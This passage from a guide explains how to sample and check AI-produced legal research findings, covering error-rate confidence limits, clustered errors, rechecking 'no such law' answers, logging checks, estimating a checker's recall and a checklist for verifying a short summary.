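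If 1% of a large set of findings are wrong, the chance that 300 random ones contain no errors is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if the team reads 300 and finds none, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation for samples without errors is:

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ sample size

A clean sample of 60 therefore gives a limit of about 5%, and a clean sample of 30 gives about 10%. (The limit is a little lower when the sample is a large part of the whole. A clean sample of 300 from these 746 would mean that at most five errors remained, or about 0.7%.)

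In the worked case, the sample would almost certainly contain errors. The team should expect about seven in 300 findings, an error rate of 2.3% with an upper limit of about 4.3%. If the team found only one error, the upper limit would be about 1.6%, and with two it would be about 2.1%.

The team's next step depends on where the errors are. Errors often cluster by question. Of the 135 provisions that Afane and colleagues found missing from the official unemployment survey, 16 concerned one question about retirement payments and 12 concerned one about alcohol and drugs. If five of the seven errors are answers to the same question, the team should read all the answers to that question. If the errors are scattered, it can read the other 446 findings or publish the survey with its estimated error rate. If it reads the 446, people will have read all 1,000 findings, and the checker will have saved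 no reading.

The number of items checked matters more than the percentage checked. In the law-review routine, an editor rechecks ten sources for an assignment of 100 footnotes. If each footnote has one source and five are still wrong, the editor has a 58% chance of missing all five. Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, teaches students to check every reference from a general chatbot but only 25% of those from tools that search an index of real papers. That is 300 references from a list of 1,200, but only ten from a list of 40. If all ten are correct, more than a fifth of the shorter list could still be wrong.

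A computer should choose the sample at random, because the first 300 rows of a survey may cover only the first few questions. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognizes every error in the sample. If the reader recognizes only 75% of errors and finds none in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.3%.

The published survey should explain how the team chose its sample. Under the Yellow Book, auditors should describe a sample's design when their findings depend on it, and state whether the results apply to the whole population. The 2.3% in this example applies only to the 746 findings from which the team drew the sample, not to the flagged findings or the 400 that report no law.

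### Testing the "no such law" findings

The 400 findings of "no such law" need a separate sample. A random sample of 300 from all 1,400 answers would include only about 86 of them, and the overall error rate could be low because the cited findings had few errors, even if the error rate among these was high. To check each one, someone has to search the state's law again.

By Afane and colleagues' figures, STARA answered "no" about 900 times and missed a law in 69 of those answers, or nearly 8%. At a similar rate, the team's 400 "no" findings would miss about 32 laws.

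A sample of 60 would then contain about five of these omissions on average, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. So 60 searches are enough to reveal a problem of that size, but if they found no omissions, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Omissions also cluster by question, so the team should sample at least one or two findings from every question that has any.

The second search must use different terms from the first, or the sample may appear free of errors only because both searches missed the same laws. Even a good second search can show only that few of the "no such law" findings are wrong in ways that this search could detect.

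### Keeping a log

GAO's outside reviewers pull the records of past reports to see how well the indexers and referencers did their work. The team's log can serve the same purpose. For each finding, it should record the section, the quoted words, the date of the version, the result of each check, the reader's decision and the reader's name.

The team can also use the log to replace borrowed rates with its own. In the worked case, readers confirm 30 of the 154 flags. They find two errors among the 100 important findings and seven in the sample of 300 from the other 746, which implies about 17 errors in all 746. The checker therefore caught 30 of about 49 errors, for an estimated recall of 61%. It also flagged 124 of roughly 950 sound findings, for a false positive rate of about 13%.

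Seven errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true recall could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. But the estimate comes from the team's own questions about statutes and regulations, so after three or four similar jobs it would be a better guide than any published test on case law.

### A short version for a single summary

Sampling makes little sense for a summary with ten claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%. If someone corrects everything that a checker with 60% recall catches, the chance is still about 18%. Reading ten provisions is usually quicker than arguing about whether to read them:

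1. Write down the question, the jurisdiction and the date that matters.
2. Open each cited section on the official site and search for any quoted words.
3. Check that the text was in force on that date.
4. Read the whole section, then the definitions and any other sections it refers to.
5. Correct or delete each claim that the text doesn't support, including any "may" that has become "must".
6. Search once more with different terms, in the regulations as well as the statute, for an exception or rule that the summary left out.

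Someone who has time to check only one claim should choose the one that would change the advice if it were wrong, and tell the reader that the others are unchecked.
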